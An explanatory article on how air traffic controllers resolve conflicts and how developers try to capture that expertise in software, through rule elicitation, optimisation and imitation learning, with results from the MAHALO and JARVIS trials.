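# Transferring Air Traffic Controllers' Expertise to AI and Automating Air Traffic Management in Stages

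## What controllers do and what is automated today

Air traffic control keeps aircraft apart and moves them along to their destinations. Licensed controllers provide it from the ground, mostly by radio. Computers show them where the aircraft are and warn them of trouble, but controllers still decide what instructions to give. Engineers have tried for more than fifty years to change that by moving the controller's skill into software and then giving the software authority in stages. Judging either step requires knowing what the controller does.

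Controllers divide the work by phase of flight. Tower controllers handle the runways, approach controllers guide aircraft towards them, and area (or en route) controllers handle the climb, the cruise and the first part of the descent. According to *The Area Controller*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, area controllers mostly find and solve conflicts, while tower and approach controllers mostly sequence aircraft for the runway. The projects that come closest to automating controllers' decisions, in Britain and at Maastricht in the Netherlands, concern area control.

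An area controller is responsible for a sector, a block of airspace with defined sides, floor and ceiling. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane et al., 2026) describes the London Area Control Centre of the British service provider NATS, which has 32 basic sectors. NATS merges and splits them to balance the workload, and usually has between 5 and 15 merged sectors open at a time. Two controllers normally share a sector. The executive, or tactical, controller talks to the pilots, while the planner looks further ahead and calls neighbouring sectors. They repeatedly scan the traffic, plan solutions to any problems they find, and issue instructions. They spend a second or two on each aircraft per scan and try not to leave any aircraft unattended for more than a minute.

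Controllers use few kinds of instruction, and choosing among them is the difficult part. A clearance instructs or permits a pilot to fly a heading, go direct to a waypoint (a named position on the route), climb or descend to a level, change speed, or call the next sector on its frequency. Pepper and colleagues needed only eleven kinds of clearance to represent common practice at London.

Two rules limit the controller's choices. First, aircraft must stay at least the separation minimum apart, which in the basic British en route course is either 5 nautical miles (NM) horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. A conflict is a prediction that two aircraft will break that minimum, so a controller can have a conflict on the screen for ten minutes while the aircraft are still safely separated. Second, before an aircraft leaves a sector, the controllers on both sides must agree where it will cross the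 boundary and at what level, and the controller handing it over must deliver it as agreed. This is called coordination.

All of this is tactical control, meaning instructions to individual aircraft over the next minutes. Flow management adjusts routes and departure times, often hours ahead, so that no sector or airport receives more traffic than it can take. EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that coordinates the flow across Europe, managed eleven million flights in 2025, according to ADS's *Red Hat to enhance EUROCONTROL air traffic management system* (2026). A poor flow plan produces delay or an overloaded sector, but controllers can still prevent a collision, whereas a poor clearance may leave a minute or two for someone to notice the error.

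### A crossing conflict in numbers

Two aircraft, A and B, are cruising at flight level 350, about 35,000 feet, on tracks that cross. A is 100 nautical miles (NM) from the crossing point and has a ground speed of 400 knots (NM per hour). B is 120 NM away and has a ground speed of 460 knots. The distances and speeds come from SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection*.

A arrives first, after 15 minutes. The formula in SKYbrary's *Vectoring Geometry* gives the distance between them at that moment:

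D = (D₂ − D₁) + (V₁ − V₂) × t₁ = (120 − 100) + (400 − 460) × 0.25 = 5 NM

Five miles is not enough, because B is still closing on the crossing point while A has only begun to move away from it, so the distance between them keeps shrinking. If the tracks cross at right angles, the closest approach is D × V₁ / √(V₁² + V₂²), or about 3.3 NM, some 22 seconds later. Under SKYbrary's rule of thumb, two aircraft at equal speed need 7.2 NM at the crossing point to keep 5 NM throughout when the tracks meet at 90 degrees, and 10 NM when they meet at 120.

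The controller can resolve the conflict in several ways. The table shows each one for a right-angled crossing in still air, assuming that turns and speed changes take effect at once. The last column shows what happens if B's ground speed is 10 knots higher than planned.

| Instruction to B | Closest approach as planned | Closest approach if B is 10 knots faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 NM | 1.6 NM |
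| Turn 5° to pass behind A, now | 11.0 NM | 9.5 NM |
| The same turn, ten minutes later | 6.0 NM | 4.3 NM |
| Slow down by 20 knots, now | 6.7 NM | just under 5.0 NM |
| Climb 1,000 feet, now | 3.3 NM, but 1,000 feet apart vertically | 1.6 NM, but 1,000 feet apart vertically |

A small early turn works very well here if it goes the right way. Turning B five degrees in the other direction would take it across in front of A with 4.5 NM between them, which is still a conflict. A turn also requires at least two transmissions, one to start it and one to return the aircraft to its route, and it usually adds distance. Speed control disturbs the flight least, but SKYbrary's *Conflict Solving* warns that separation builds slowly and that the controller has to keep checking whether the crews comply and the wind has changed.

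A level change is often the easiest solution. According to SKYbrary's *Basic Controller Techniques* (2025), it usually solves a conflict in under a minute. Every modern display marks a climbing aircraft with an arrow, so the controller can easily see whether the pilot has complied. But a level change usually takes an aircraft away from its most efficient level, and a temporary climb requires a descent afterwards. It may also create a new conflict with a third aircraft just above or below. Because aircraft flying in opposite directions use alternate levels, a climb of only 1,000 feet puts B at a level meant for oncoming traffic. This is acceptable for a few minutes at a crossing, but much less so if B's radio fails and it stays there.

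In a variation of this problem, B is at flight level 330 and asks for 370, which takes it up through A's level. The controller could clear B all the way, expecting it to be 1,000 feet above A before the two come close. B would have to climb 3,000 feet to get there, which takes two minutes at 1,500 feet a minute. But a heavy aircraft near its ceiling may manage only 200 feet a minute, and would need fifteen minutes. Alternatively, the controller could clear B to level 340, 1,000 feet below A, and give it the rest of the climb once the two have passed. This delays the climb and requires another call, but B levels off below A and stays there even if the controller is distracted, the frequency is blocked, or B climbs slowly.

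Controllers call this ensured separation. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a fail-safe way of working, which NATS teaches its trainees from the first course. The aircraft must stay apart even if the controller issues no further instruction, whatever the weather or the pilot's response time. This standard is stricter than never breaking the minimum separation. A controller who clears B straight through A's level has not ensured separation, even if the two aircraft happen to stay far enough apart.

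Where vertical separation is not available, the controller needs extra horizontal distance to be equally sure that the aircraft will stay apart, and needs more of it the further ahead the prediction reaches. In *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, Hendrickx lists the margins that engineers there required of ARGOS, a prototype for automating control: 5 NM for the present, 6 NM for a prediction one minute ahead and 8 NM for one eight minutes ahead. Slowing B by 20 knots gives a predicted separation of 6.7 NM a quarter of an hour ahead, which is below even the eight-minute margin, while the early turn comfortably exceeds that margin.

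### The part that is hard to write down

The arithmetic above is easy to program, and so are many of the controller's rules of thumb, because SKYbrary and the training manuals state them. Examples include turning the aircraft that is behind, moving the one that made the request, and preferring a climb to a descent. The exceptions are harder to program because the same SKYbrary entries allow the controller to depart from each of these rules when the wider traffic calls for it, but give no method for weighing one consideration against another.

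The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such skill tacit knowledge and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist, for example, can stay upright without being able to explain how. Controllers' tacit knowledge is mostly judgement about cases that the rules leave open.

Timing is one of them. In the crossing example, a turn ten minutes later still works on paper, and waiting can help because the wind or a pilot's request may remove the conflict without any intervention. But each minute of waiting reduces the margin. SKYbrary calls for a margin of the separation minimum plus "some small buffer" for uncertainties, but gives no number. Experienced controllers adjust the margin for things they cannot measure. NATS researchers told Karp and Iannotta, writing in *Aerospace America*, that controllers do not know the exact wind aloft, how fast a pilot will climb or what cruising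 speed the aircraft will reach.

The controller also has to decide which aircraft to move. The textbook choice may be wrong if it turns an aircraft towards the sector boundary, or towards a third aircraft that will need the same space in five minutes. The decision also affects neighbouring sectors. A direct route that solves the conflict can bring a flight early into an overloaded sector, and the next controller may refuse it, so a good controller knows what that colleague is likely to accept before calling.

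Some of a controller's skill is recognition. On fixed routes, an experienced controller knows without calculating that an aircraft at one point and another at a second will meet at a third. This knowledge is specific to the local airspace, and it loses much of its value where airlines may file any route they like, because conflicts then stop recurring in the same places.

Software may still be able to reproduce this skill, but a developer who writes down only what the manuals contain will get the ordinary cases right and have little guidance on the rest. Carvell and colleagues say that good controlling is hard to turn into numbers, so they want expert instructors to watch and grade any software that attempts it.

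### What the existing tools do

Controllers already use many automated tools, mostly to see and predict traffic. Trajectory prediction estimates where each aircraft will be over the coming minutes from its flight plan, its clearances, the wind and a performance model for its type. Other tools depend on these predictions. Medium-term conflict detection compares the predicted paths and automatically marks conflicts on the display. A what-if probe lets the controller test a clearance before issuing it. Monitoring aids flag aircraft that stray from their clearances, and data links carry routine messages that once required a voice call.

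These are backed up by safety nets, which controllers do not expect to need in normal work. Short-term conflict alert warns the controller when two aircraft are about to come too close, and a separate collision-avoidance system in the cockpit can instruct the pilots to climb or descend.

Predictions of an aircraft's path are still rough, particularly when it is changing level. Pepper and colleagues compared a week of real descents by Boeing 737-800s with the predictions of EUROCONTROL's standard performance model, and found an average error of 1,009 feet a minute in the rate of descent. Their own model, fitted to local traffic, reduced the error to 566 feet a minute. Over two minutes, even the smaller error exceeds the vertical separation minimum, which is a good reason for controllers to hold aircraft at safe intermediate levels instead of relying on the prediction.

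Newer tools at airports also mainly monitor traffic. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* describes tests of Aimee at London Heathrow and Singapore Changi. The system uses panoramic cameras to track aircraft on the ground and alerts controllers to possible conflicts.

Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no system in operation automates the controller's decision. This agrees with EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, which describes a future system that would propose the best solutions, or carry them out itself under certain conditions. Some current control systems include a tactical controller tool which, according to SKYbrary, checks a pair of aircraft on request and may propose a heading for one or both. The controller still decides whether to use it. Carvell and colleagues' further claim that the available tools identify conflicts without suggesting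 what to do is therefore a little too strong.

The announcements of 2026 give no reason to revise that judgement. The most prominent new system in the United States, SMART, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched in September, is a flow management tool. It combines 200 streams of data to predict congestion so that specialists can recommend remedies, according to General Aviation News' *FAA Launches New AI Air Traffic Control Tool* (2026). Controllers keep final authority, according to WFTV's *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight routes* (2026).

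### Why service providers want more

The most common argument for automating more is a shortage of controllers. In *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, the FAA set a target of 12,563 certified controllers and counted about 11,000 in April 2026, with another 4,000 people in training. Training takes two to three years, and many trainees do not finish. For fiscal 2026, the agency planned to hire 2,200 people and expected to lose 743 trainees at its academy alone. It met the hiring goal with a record 2,235 hires, but *FAA Breaks ATC Hiring Record, But More Work Remains* (Daleo, 2026) reported that the number of certified controllers was still hundreds below target in August. Overtime costs rose from $110 million in 2021 to $259 million in 2025.

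The size of the shortage depends on a disputed assumption about how much of the time controllers are available for duty. Cooper's *FAA slashes hiring target* reports that two years earlier the FAA had forecast a need for 14,633 controllers. Against that figure, the April gap would be about 3,600 instead of 1,600. The agency reached its lower target by assuming greater availability. According to FLYING Magazine, the controllers' union had no say in the change and rejects the model behind it.

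The FAA's own plan also weakens the argument that a shortage of controllers is a reason to automate control. American controllers spend about four hours of an eight-hour shift handling traffic, and local managers still draw up the rosters by hand. The agency calculates that better scheduling software could raise the four hours to more than five, which would be enough to meet the target. A tool that only proposes clearances would not reduce the number of controllers needed unless it let them handle more aircraft safely. The FAA (2026) wants artificial intelligence mainly for simulating and managing traffic before the day of departure, which is again flow management.

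In Europe, the case for automation rests more on traffic growth. The Maastricht centre handled 1,829,242 flights in 2025, 2% more than the year before, according to EUROCONTROL (2026). ADS gives a forecast of 12.4 million flights a year across the European network by 2031. NATS also expects about 2% annual growth and doubts that its workforce can keep pace. Pepper and colleagues also cite drones and air taxis as sources of added load, and conclude that small improvements to current tools will probably not be enough.

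Nearly every solution to a conflict adds delay or burns more fuel. A turn lengthens the route, and a held climb keeps an aircraft in thicker air for longer. Software that compared many more solutions than a person has time for might find ones that add less delay or burn less fuel. However, Hendrickx, listing the benefits expected at Maastricht, says only that the computer is "maybe more performant" on environmental measures. The firmer hope at Maastricht is that the computer will handle routine traffic and leave the complicated cases to controllers.

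## Writing down controllers' rules and copying their recorded decisions

Software has to choose clearances that a good controller would accept before it can handle routine conflicts for controllers. Developers have tried to teach it to do this in two ways. In knowledge elicitation, they ask controllers how they decide and turn the answers into rules. In imitation learning, they record what controllers do and train software to do the same. Anyone can read the elicited rules, but they cover only what controllers can put into words, whereas imitation learning can reproduce habits that no controller has described but doesn't capture the reasons for them.

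### Asking controllers how they decide

If a developer asks in general how to solve a crossing conflict, the controller will probably give the textbook answer, which is to turn the aircraft that is behind. The developer can learn more by asking about a particular case, because a controller who cannot list the exceptions to a rule may still recognise one when it comes up.

Cognitive task analysis covers structured methods for finding out what an expert notices, expects and decides. It often starts with a hierarchical task analysis, which divides a job into smaller and smaller goals until each is small enough to ask about. For example, keeping two aircraft apart divides into noticing that they converge, estimating how close they will come, choosing which one to move, choosing when, and checking that the pilot complies. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results,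 the SafeTeam project begins its method for designing human-machine teams with this kind of analysis and interviews.

The critical decision method examines single cases in more depth. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed it in the 1980s, largely through interviews with fire commanders. The interviewer asks the expert to recount a difficult incident they handled, from beginning to end. Together they draw up a timeline and mark the points where the expert could have acted differently. For each point, the interviewer asks what the expert could see, what they expected to happen next, which other actions they considered and why they rejected them. Finally, the interviewer changes a detail of the case and asks whether the expert would have decided differently.

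Suppose a controller waited four minutes before solving a crossing conflict and then turned aircraft A, although B was behind. When questioned, the controller might explain the wait by saying that A's airline usually asks to descend at about that point, which would have removed the conflict. The controller might also say that turning B would have taken it towards a sector whose controller had just refused extra traffic by phone. The developer can then add two conditions to the textbook rule. A what-if question may add a third, such as how long the controller would have waited.

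Replaying a recording of the radar display helps the controller remember and lets the developer attach each explanation to the exact traffic data. Replay works best if the interviewer stops the recording before the outcome appears. Otherwise the controller may justify the instruction by what happened afterwards.

None of these methods guarantees that the stated reason is the real one. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed psychological experiments in 1977 and concluded that people often explain their own behaviour with a plausible theory instead of its actual cause. A controller who recognised a familiar situation and acted on it may sincerely give the textbook reason. Controllers also disagree, so someone has to decide whose rule goes into the software.

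*A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) reports that developers applied rule-based expert systems to conflict resolution as early as the 1980s. Writing rules for such systems is difficult because even perfect interviews cannot cover every combination of considerations. If a decision depends on only ten yes-or-no considerations, there are 1,024 possible combinations, too many to ask an expert about one by one. The developer has to put the rules in some order of priority without knowing whether that order will hold in cases nobody discussed. An exception that corrects the software's behaviour in one exercise may make it worse in another.

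### Hawk's rules and Falcon's search

Hawk is the most fully described recent example of elicitation. It is an agent from Project Bluebird, the partnership of NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter that also built the digital twin of British airspace. Carvell and colleagues report that its rules came from long interviews with experts, the developers' reading of training material, and discussions with instructors about how the agent performed in exercises.

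Discussions with instructors probably matter most for capturing tacit knowledge. The NATS basic course has about 30 practice exercises of increasing difficulty, and Project Bluebird recreated them in the digital twin so that agents could run them at will. Instructors watched the agents control traffic and commented much as they would with a trainee. An instructor who could not have stated a rule in advance can often say that a particular turn came too late, and the developer can then ask what would have been early enough.

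Hawk applies its rules through a decision tree, a series of questions about the traffic in which each answer leads to another question or to an instruction. The main rules maintain safety and resolve conflicts. Hawk uses a separate set of iterative rules to try to shorten each aircraft's path and reduce the time it spends below its cruising level. Because the sets are separate, developers can adjust Hawk's efficiency without rewriting its safety rules. But a shorter path can create a new conflict, so Hawk still has to check the traffic after every improvement.

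In one exercise, two aircraft had to exchange levels, much as B had to climb through A's level in the earlier example. Hawk gave them complementary headings, which moved them apart sideways so that they could then change levels safely. This takes more instructions, but safety no longer depends on how fast either aircraft climbs.

Falcon, the project's other prototype, has no such rules about what to do in each situation. It represents the plan for each aircraft as a sequence of waypoints and flight levels and searches for a set of plans that keeps the aircraft apart and delivers each one to its agreed exit as efficiently as possible. Its search method is CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, which works by repeated guessing:

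1. The program writes the whole plan as a list of numbers, *m*, and draws a batch of random variations around it. Each variation is *x = m + σy*, where *σ* sets the general size of the changes and *y* comes from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. It works out what would happen under each variation and ranks them by a score that combines safety, efficiency and the exit conditions.
3. It moves *m* to a weighted average of the best variations.
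4. It reshapes the distribution so that the next batch favours the kinds of change that have just worked. A table of numbers called the covariance matrix holds this shape, including which changes work well together, such as an earlier turn with a smaller angle.
5. It adjusts *σ* and starts again, until the plans stop improving or time runs out.

The method needs only the ranking, so it can handle a score that jumps when two aircraft come within 5 NM of each other. It does not guarantee the best plan, or even a safe one, so the software must check the result before using it.

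Falcon can find solutions that no controller mentioned in an interview, but it still depends on expert judgement because someone has to write the score. If a wider turn adds two miles to the flight and three miles to the separation, the weights in the score determine whether the wider turn scores better. SKYbrary's entries leave open how to weigh one consideration against another, and in Falcon whoever sets the weights has to decide this. An instructor may find it harder to correct a weight than a rule, since changing one weight can alter every plan.

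Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) write in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* that optimising methods perform well but are hard to verify and explain, whereas rule-based systems are transparent but rarely check whether a solution stays safe when conditions vary. Their agent, Mallard, uses rules to generate a solution, then tests it in a simulator that includes random variation. Mallard works only in airspace with predefined satellite-guided routes. It chooses among fixed lanes instead of arbitrary headings, which removes many of the combinations that make rules hard to write.

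### Training software to copy

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation. The developer collects traffic situations, each paired with the instruction a controller gave. A model receives a situation and assigns a probability to every possible instruction. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the instruction the controller chose. In use, the software gives the instruction with the highest probability.

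How the developer describes the situation limits what the model can copy. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues describe one such model from MAHALO, a research project under SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management. Its input was an image of 128 by 64 pixels showing which headings and speeds would bring an aircraft into conflict. Controllers can use the same image, called a solution space diagram. The model's output was one of sixteen labels, each covering a range of turns, so a right turn of 13 degrees was labelled "11 to 15 degrees". Nunes, Borst and colleagues (2021) point out in *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control* that the diagram leaves out altitude and covers only the next manoeuvre, so it shows how to avoid the other aircraft but not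 when to turn back on course.

Other studies have left out level changes as well. Yash Guleria's group at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore predicted first which aircraft a controller would move, then when, then by how much. Guleria, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *A Machine Learning Framework for Predicting ATC Conflict Resolution Strategies*, regard learning a controller's preferences as the key to tools that controllers will accept. According to *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control*, the group later recorded more than 570 conflicts to model two controllers, and those models could predict only heading changes. Yet two of the studies in the survey found that controllers prefer level changes, which are often the easiest way to resolve a conflict.

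Copying can also fail when two solutions are equally good. If a controller turns an aircraft 15 degrees left in half of the recordings and 15 degrees right in the other half, a model that predicts the average will send it straight ahead into the conflict. MAHALO's labels avoided this because the model had to pick one range of turns. A model that predicts the aircraft, the direction and the angle separately may still combine parts of two good solutions into a bad one.

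Developers use inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer what the controller was aiming for. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the developer supplies a reward, a number that scores each outcome, and the software finds the behaviour that scores highest by trial and error. In the inverse method, the software takes the controller's recorded behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it.

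The developer lists what a controller might care about, such as separation, added distance and the number of instructions, and gives each a provisional weight. The software then finds the best way to control the recorded traffic under those weights and compares the result with what the controllers did. If its solution brings aircraft closer together than the controllers did, the software raises the weight on separation. It repeats the process until its traffic resembles theirs.

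Suppose a controller can pass B behind A at 6 NM, which adds one mile of flight, or at 9 NM, which adds three, and chooses 9. Let *s* be the weight on a mile of separation and *d* the weight on a mile of added distance. The choice implies that 9*s* − 3*d* is greater than 6*s* − *d*, so *s* must be more than two thirds of *d*. If the same controller rejected a 12 NM pass that would have added seven miles, then *s* must also be less than four thirds of *d*. Many such choices narrow the range further.

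Weights inferred in this way can apply to traffic that nobody has recorded, where a clone has nothing to copy. But many different rewards can fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes every choice equally good, so developers must add assumptions to rule out such rewards. A consideration missing from the list causes a subtler error. If the controller chose 9 NM because the next sector had asked for it by phone, the method will give separation too much weight.

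Some studies of air traffic control fall between the two methods. According to the survey, Regtuit and colleagues sorted a controller's past solutions into typical strategies and then rewarded an agent for following them. Tran and colleagues trained a second neural network to measure how closely an agent's solutions resembled those of controllers. Both groups reward the agent for resembling controllers, so it may learn to copy their actions without learning the purpose of those actions.

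### How small errors add up

A clone's accuracy on recorded traffic can overstate how well it will control traffic, because its own instructions change the situations it has to handle next. A slightly late turn puts an aircraft where a controller would seldom have put it. The recordings contain few such situations, so the clone's next instruction is more likely to be wrong and may take the aircraft even further from anything recorded.

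In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put an upper limit on this effect. Let *T* be the number of decisions in a run and *ε* the clone's average error rate on the traffic that experts produce. If *T* is 100 and *ε* is 0.001, the chances of an error at each decision add up to *Tε* = 0.1. In the worst case, all of that chance falls on the first decision, and a clone that gets it wrong makes all 100 decisions wrong. The expected number of errors is then 0.1 × 100, or *T*²*ε* = 10. If the first error is equally likely at every decision, the expected number is about 5, but it still grows with the square of *T*, so doubling the length of a run can quadruple the number of errors.

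The following year, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published a remedy called dataset aggregation. The software controls traffic in a simulator, and experts state what they would have done in the situations that its decisions led to. The developer adds these corrections to the training data, retrains the model and repeats the process. The expected number of errors then falls to the order of *Tε*, which is 0.1 in the example, provided that the error rate of 0.001 now holds in the situations that the software creates and that an expert could recover from a single mistake within a few decisions.

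The limit of 10 is a worst case, since many imperfect clearances do no harm, especially in light traffic. Still, pure copying is less reliable in air traffic control because good controllers practise ensured separation. They rarely let aircraft get into situations that require a rescue, so the better the controllers, the fewer rescues there are to copy. Dataset aggregation fills that gap, but it requires many hours of corrections from expert controllers, who are in short supply. Preference learning takes less of their time, since they only have to say which of two solutions is better.

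### What the recordings leave out

A typical recording contains the aircraft's positions and the controller's instructions, but not the reasons for those instructions. A controller may turn an aircraft to avoid a conflict, to space it behind another or because the pilot asked to avoid a storm, and all three turns can look the same on radar.

The recordings also leave out the options that controllers rejected. Most scans of the display end without an instruction, and the data do not show whether the controller decided to wait or had not yet noticed the problem, so a model may learn to wait in both cases. In an interview, the controller can say which it was, at least if asked soon enough.

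A radar recording also lacks the phone calls between sectors and what the planner tells the executive across the desk. Service providers usually keep phone recordings, but developers have to transcribe the calls and match them to the traffic before a model can use them. Without the calls, an instruction that carried out an agreement between sectors looks like the controller's own preference.

Recordings contain too few emergencies to learn from. An event that occurs in one conflict out of 10,000 has about a 6% chance of appearing among 570 recorded conflicts. Interviews are better for emergencies because the critical decision method starts with unusual incidents, and a single good account can provide a rule. Developers can also stage emergencies in a simulator, but only the ones they can imagine.

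The choice of whom to record also matters. In one experiment described in the survey, undergraduates with three hours of training in air traffic control used level changes for 72% of their solutions, speed changes for 19% and heading changes for 9%, whereas professional controllers rarely use speed changes. Students are easier to recruit, but software trained on their decisions would copy habits that controllers do not have.

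### Whether controllers agree with themselves

Copying a controller's decisions assumes that the controller makes them consistently. MAHALO tested this by giving each controller the same six conflicts six times, with the sector rotated so that they would not recognise the repeats. Westin and colleagues found that a few controllers turned the same aircraft the same way and left about the same separation every time. Most varied which aircraft they moved, which way they turned it and how much separation they left.

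Such variation limits how accurate a personal model can be. If a controller chooses one solution in four of six identical situations and something else in the other two, a model given only the traffic data can match at most four of the six decisions. The mismatches need not be errors, since several solutions may be equally safe. Developers therefore have to measure how consistently controllers repeat their own decisions before judging a model by how often it matches them.

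Two of the studies in *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* suggest that more experienced controllers are more consistent. Regtuit and colleagues also showed that software can separate a controller's main strategies from occasional departures from them. They asked a controller to switch among three strategies on purpose, and their clustering method recovered all three. This was an easier test than ordinary work, where nobody knows in advance how many strategies a controller uses.

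Controllers tend to accept their own solutions, but not always. In MUFASA, MAHALO's predecessor, sixteen controllers received suggestions that were disguised replays of their own earlier decisions. Westin and colleagues report that the controllers accepted these more often than other suggestions, agreed with them more and responded faster. In a later experiment, controllers accepted 77.8% of suggestions in their own style and 66.7% of those in a colleague's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

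Guleria's group compared two controllers in more detail. One was very consistent and accepted the other's solution only when it looked identical to the one they would have chosen. The other had less radar experience and sometimes preferred the colleague's solution because it seemed more efficient. Consistent controllers, who are the easiest to copy, may also be the least willing to accept solutions that differ from their own, but two people are far too few to establish this.

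### What MAHALO found

MAHALO (Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation) is the largest test of whether controllers prefer software that solves conflicts as they do. Its researchers ran two field studies, one in Italy and one in Sweden. Westin and colleagues report 34 working controllers and analysed data from 32 (18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden) because the data for the other two were faulty. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, give the total as 35 in one place and 36 in another.

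Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand in a simulated sector with up to 22 aircraft. Each conflict involved two aircraft at the same altitude, on course to reach the same point at the same time. Four to six weeks later, the controllers returned to supervise an automated agent that handled routine tasks such as handovers and suggested a turn when it detected a conflict. The controller could accept the turn, adjust it by a few degrees, reverse its direction or change the altitude instead. Only the Swedish version had a button for rejecting the suggestion, so "acceptance" meant something slightly different in the two countries.

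The suggestions came from three sources. Group suggestions came from the image-based clone described above, trained on 720 recorded solutions for the Italian study and 1,296 for the Swedish one. The researchers also tried to train a clone for each controller, but 36 solutions per person were too few, so they wrote each "personal" model by hand from patterns in that controller's repeated solutions. Optimised suggestions came from a conventional conflict-solving program that did not take the controllers' habits into account. Reinforcement learning set the program's look-ahead time and target separation.

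Each suggestion appeared in one of three displays. The simplest showed a line for the proposed heading, the second added the solution space diagram, and the third also added a written explanation that included the intended separation. Every controller saw all nine combinations of the three kinds of suggestion and three displays in each of two conflicts, one with tracks crossing at 68 degrees and the other at 134 degrees.

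| | Italy, 68° | Italy, 134° | Sweden, 68° | Sweden, 134° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Optimised mostly taken unchanged; personal and group mostly nudged | No significant difference | Personal mostly taken unchanged; optimised often nudged; group often nudged or reversed | Personal and group mostly taken unchanged; optimised often nudged or reversed |
| Agreement | Optimised highest | Depended on the display | Personal and optimised above group | Personal and group above optimised |
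| Workload | No significant difference | Rose as suggestions became less personal | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The results do not show a general preference for personal suggestions. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, controllers rated the optimised suggestions as more like their own solutions than the personal ones were. They changed the separation in the optimised suggestions by 0.54 NM on average, compared with 1.62 NM for the personal ones. In the Swedish version of the same conflict, controllers instead changed the optimised suggestions more, by 2.02 NM compared with 0.70 NM for the personal ones. The one effect on workload was weak, and pairwise comparisons found no significant difference between any two kinds of suggestion.

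Part of the explanation is that "optimised" meant different things in MAHALO's Italian and Swedish programs. The Italian program turned an aircraft by about 15 degrees about 20 seconds into the scenario and aimed for 6 to 8 NM of separation. The Swedish one waited more than a minute and a half and aimed for about 10.5 NM. The personal models were also unreliable, since each was based on six solutions to a conflict that most controllers did not solve consistently.

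Separation distance was the most useful clue to how controllers would respond. Westin and colleagues divided the controllers into halves by how close their usual separation was to the optimised program's target. They found eleven significant differences between the halves, and in ten of them the controllers who were closer to the target responded better. If the researchers tested every measure in every combination, they made 84 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about four significant ones. Chance would not explain why ten of the eleven differences went in the same direction, although the comparisons are not independent because they involve the same people.

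The displays had no significant overall effect on any measure, and results were slightly worse with the fuller ones. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, more information raised agreement with the group suggestions and lowered agreement with the personal and optimised ones. Westin and colleagues suggest that showing controllers the intended separation also lets them see that it is not the one they would have chosen. A fuller explanation may therefore lead controllers to reject more suggestions, and some of those rejections will be correct.

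Cocchioni and colleagues go further, concluding that MAHALO and MUFASA demonstrated that personalisation makes a tool more acceptable. MUFASA supports this better than MAHALO. They also state that matching the group's preferences brings no added benefit, but Swedish controllers agreed with the group suggestions much more than with the optimised ones in the 134-degree conflict. The data better support their more cautious recommendation that software should look for the best solution and adjust it to the controller's preferences where that is safe, starting with separation distance. Starting there would also need much less data than copying a whole controller, because the software would have to learn only one number per controller. Cocchioni and colleagues add that optimisation by machine learning probably suits planning across several sectors better than tactical control, where controllers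 need a tool to behave predictably.

Software that matches a controller's habits may copy poor solutions along with good ones, but ignoring those habits can lead controllers to reject sound advice. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, by Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), combines MAHALO's findings with those of ARTIMATION, a related project that tested 11 controllers and 10 students. It reports that some participants rejected valid solutions simply because they would have solved the conflict differently. MAHALO's coordinator, Stefano Bonelli, told CORDIS for *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* that controllers were willing to use the system but less keen to act on its solutions without inspecting them first. A safety engineer would want controllers to inspect the solutions of a tool that only gives advice, but doing so reduces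 the time the tool can save.

### Expert rules against learned preferences

A trial of the Air Traffic Controllers' Digital Assistant (ATC-DA) in Toulouse in spring 2025 compared elicitation and imitation directly. ATC-DA is one of three assistants developed by SESAR's JARVIS project, led by the aerospace company Collins. The SESAR Joint Undertaking gives the project's dates as June 2023 to May 2026 and its cost as €15.8 million. ENAC, the French civil aviation university, ran the trial with Airbus Defence and Space. They had collected the first training data between May and July 2024, according to ENAC's *JARVIS (SESAR 3 Research Project)* (2024).

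The assistant divides the work between two programs. TESLA, a tactical controller tool from Airbus, predicts the aircraft's paths, detects conflicts and works out conflict-free alternatives. CORA then ranks those alternatives by what controllers are likely to prefer. Imitation affects only this ranking. A badly trained ranking may annoy the controller or put a clumsy solution first, but every solution on the list has already passed TESLA's check for conflicts. Errors in copying controllers' decisions are therefore much less dangerous than in an agent that chose clearances by itself, though the controller still depends on TESLA's predictions.

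Controllers with more than ten years of experience on en route radar worked through traffic scenarios over three days under three conditions. In the reference condition, they used TESLA without CORA's ranking. In another, CORA ranked the solutions using rules from expert judgement, and in the third it used a model trained on real controllers' decisions. The sessions took place on 3–7 March and 24–28 March. ENAC first called the earlier session a validation (ENAC, 2025), but later described it as a dry run and the second session as the first real-time validation (ENAC, 2025). ENAC planned another validation for May with additional controllers.

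The comparison could show service providers whether they need a trained model. If rules from a few experts produce rankings as good as a trained model's, a provider can avoid collecting large amounts of data and certifying a model that is hard to inspect. If the trained model does clearly better, controllers' decisions must contain something useful that the experts did not put into words.

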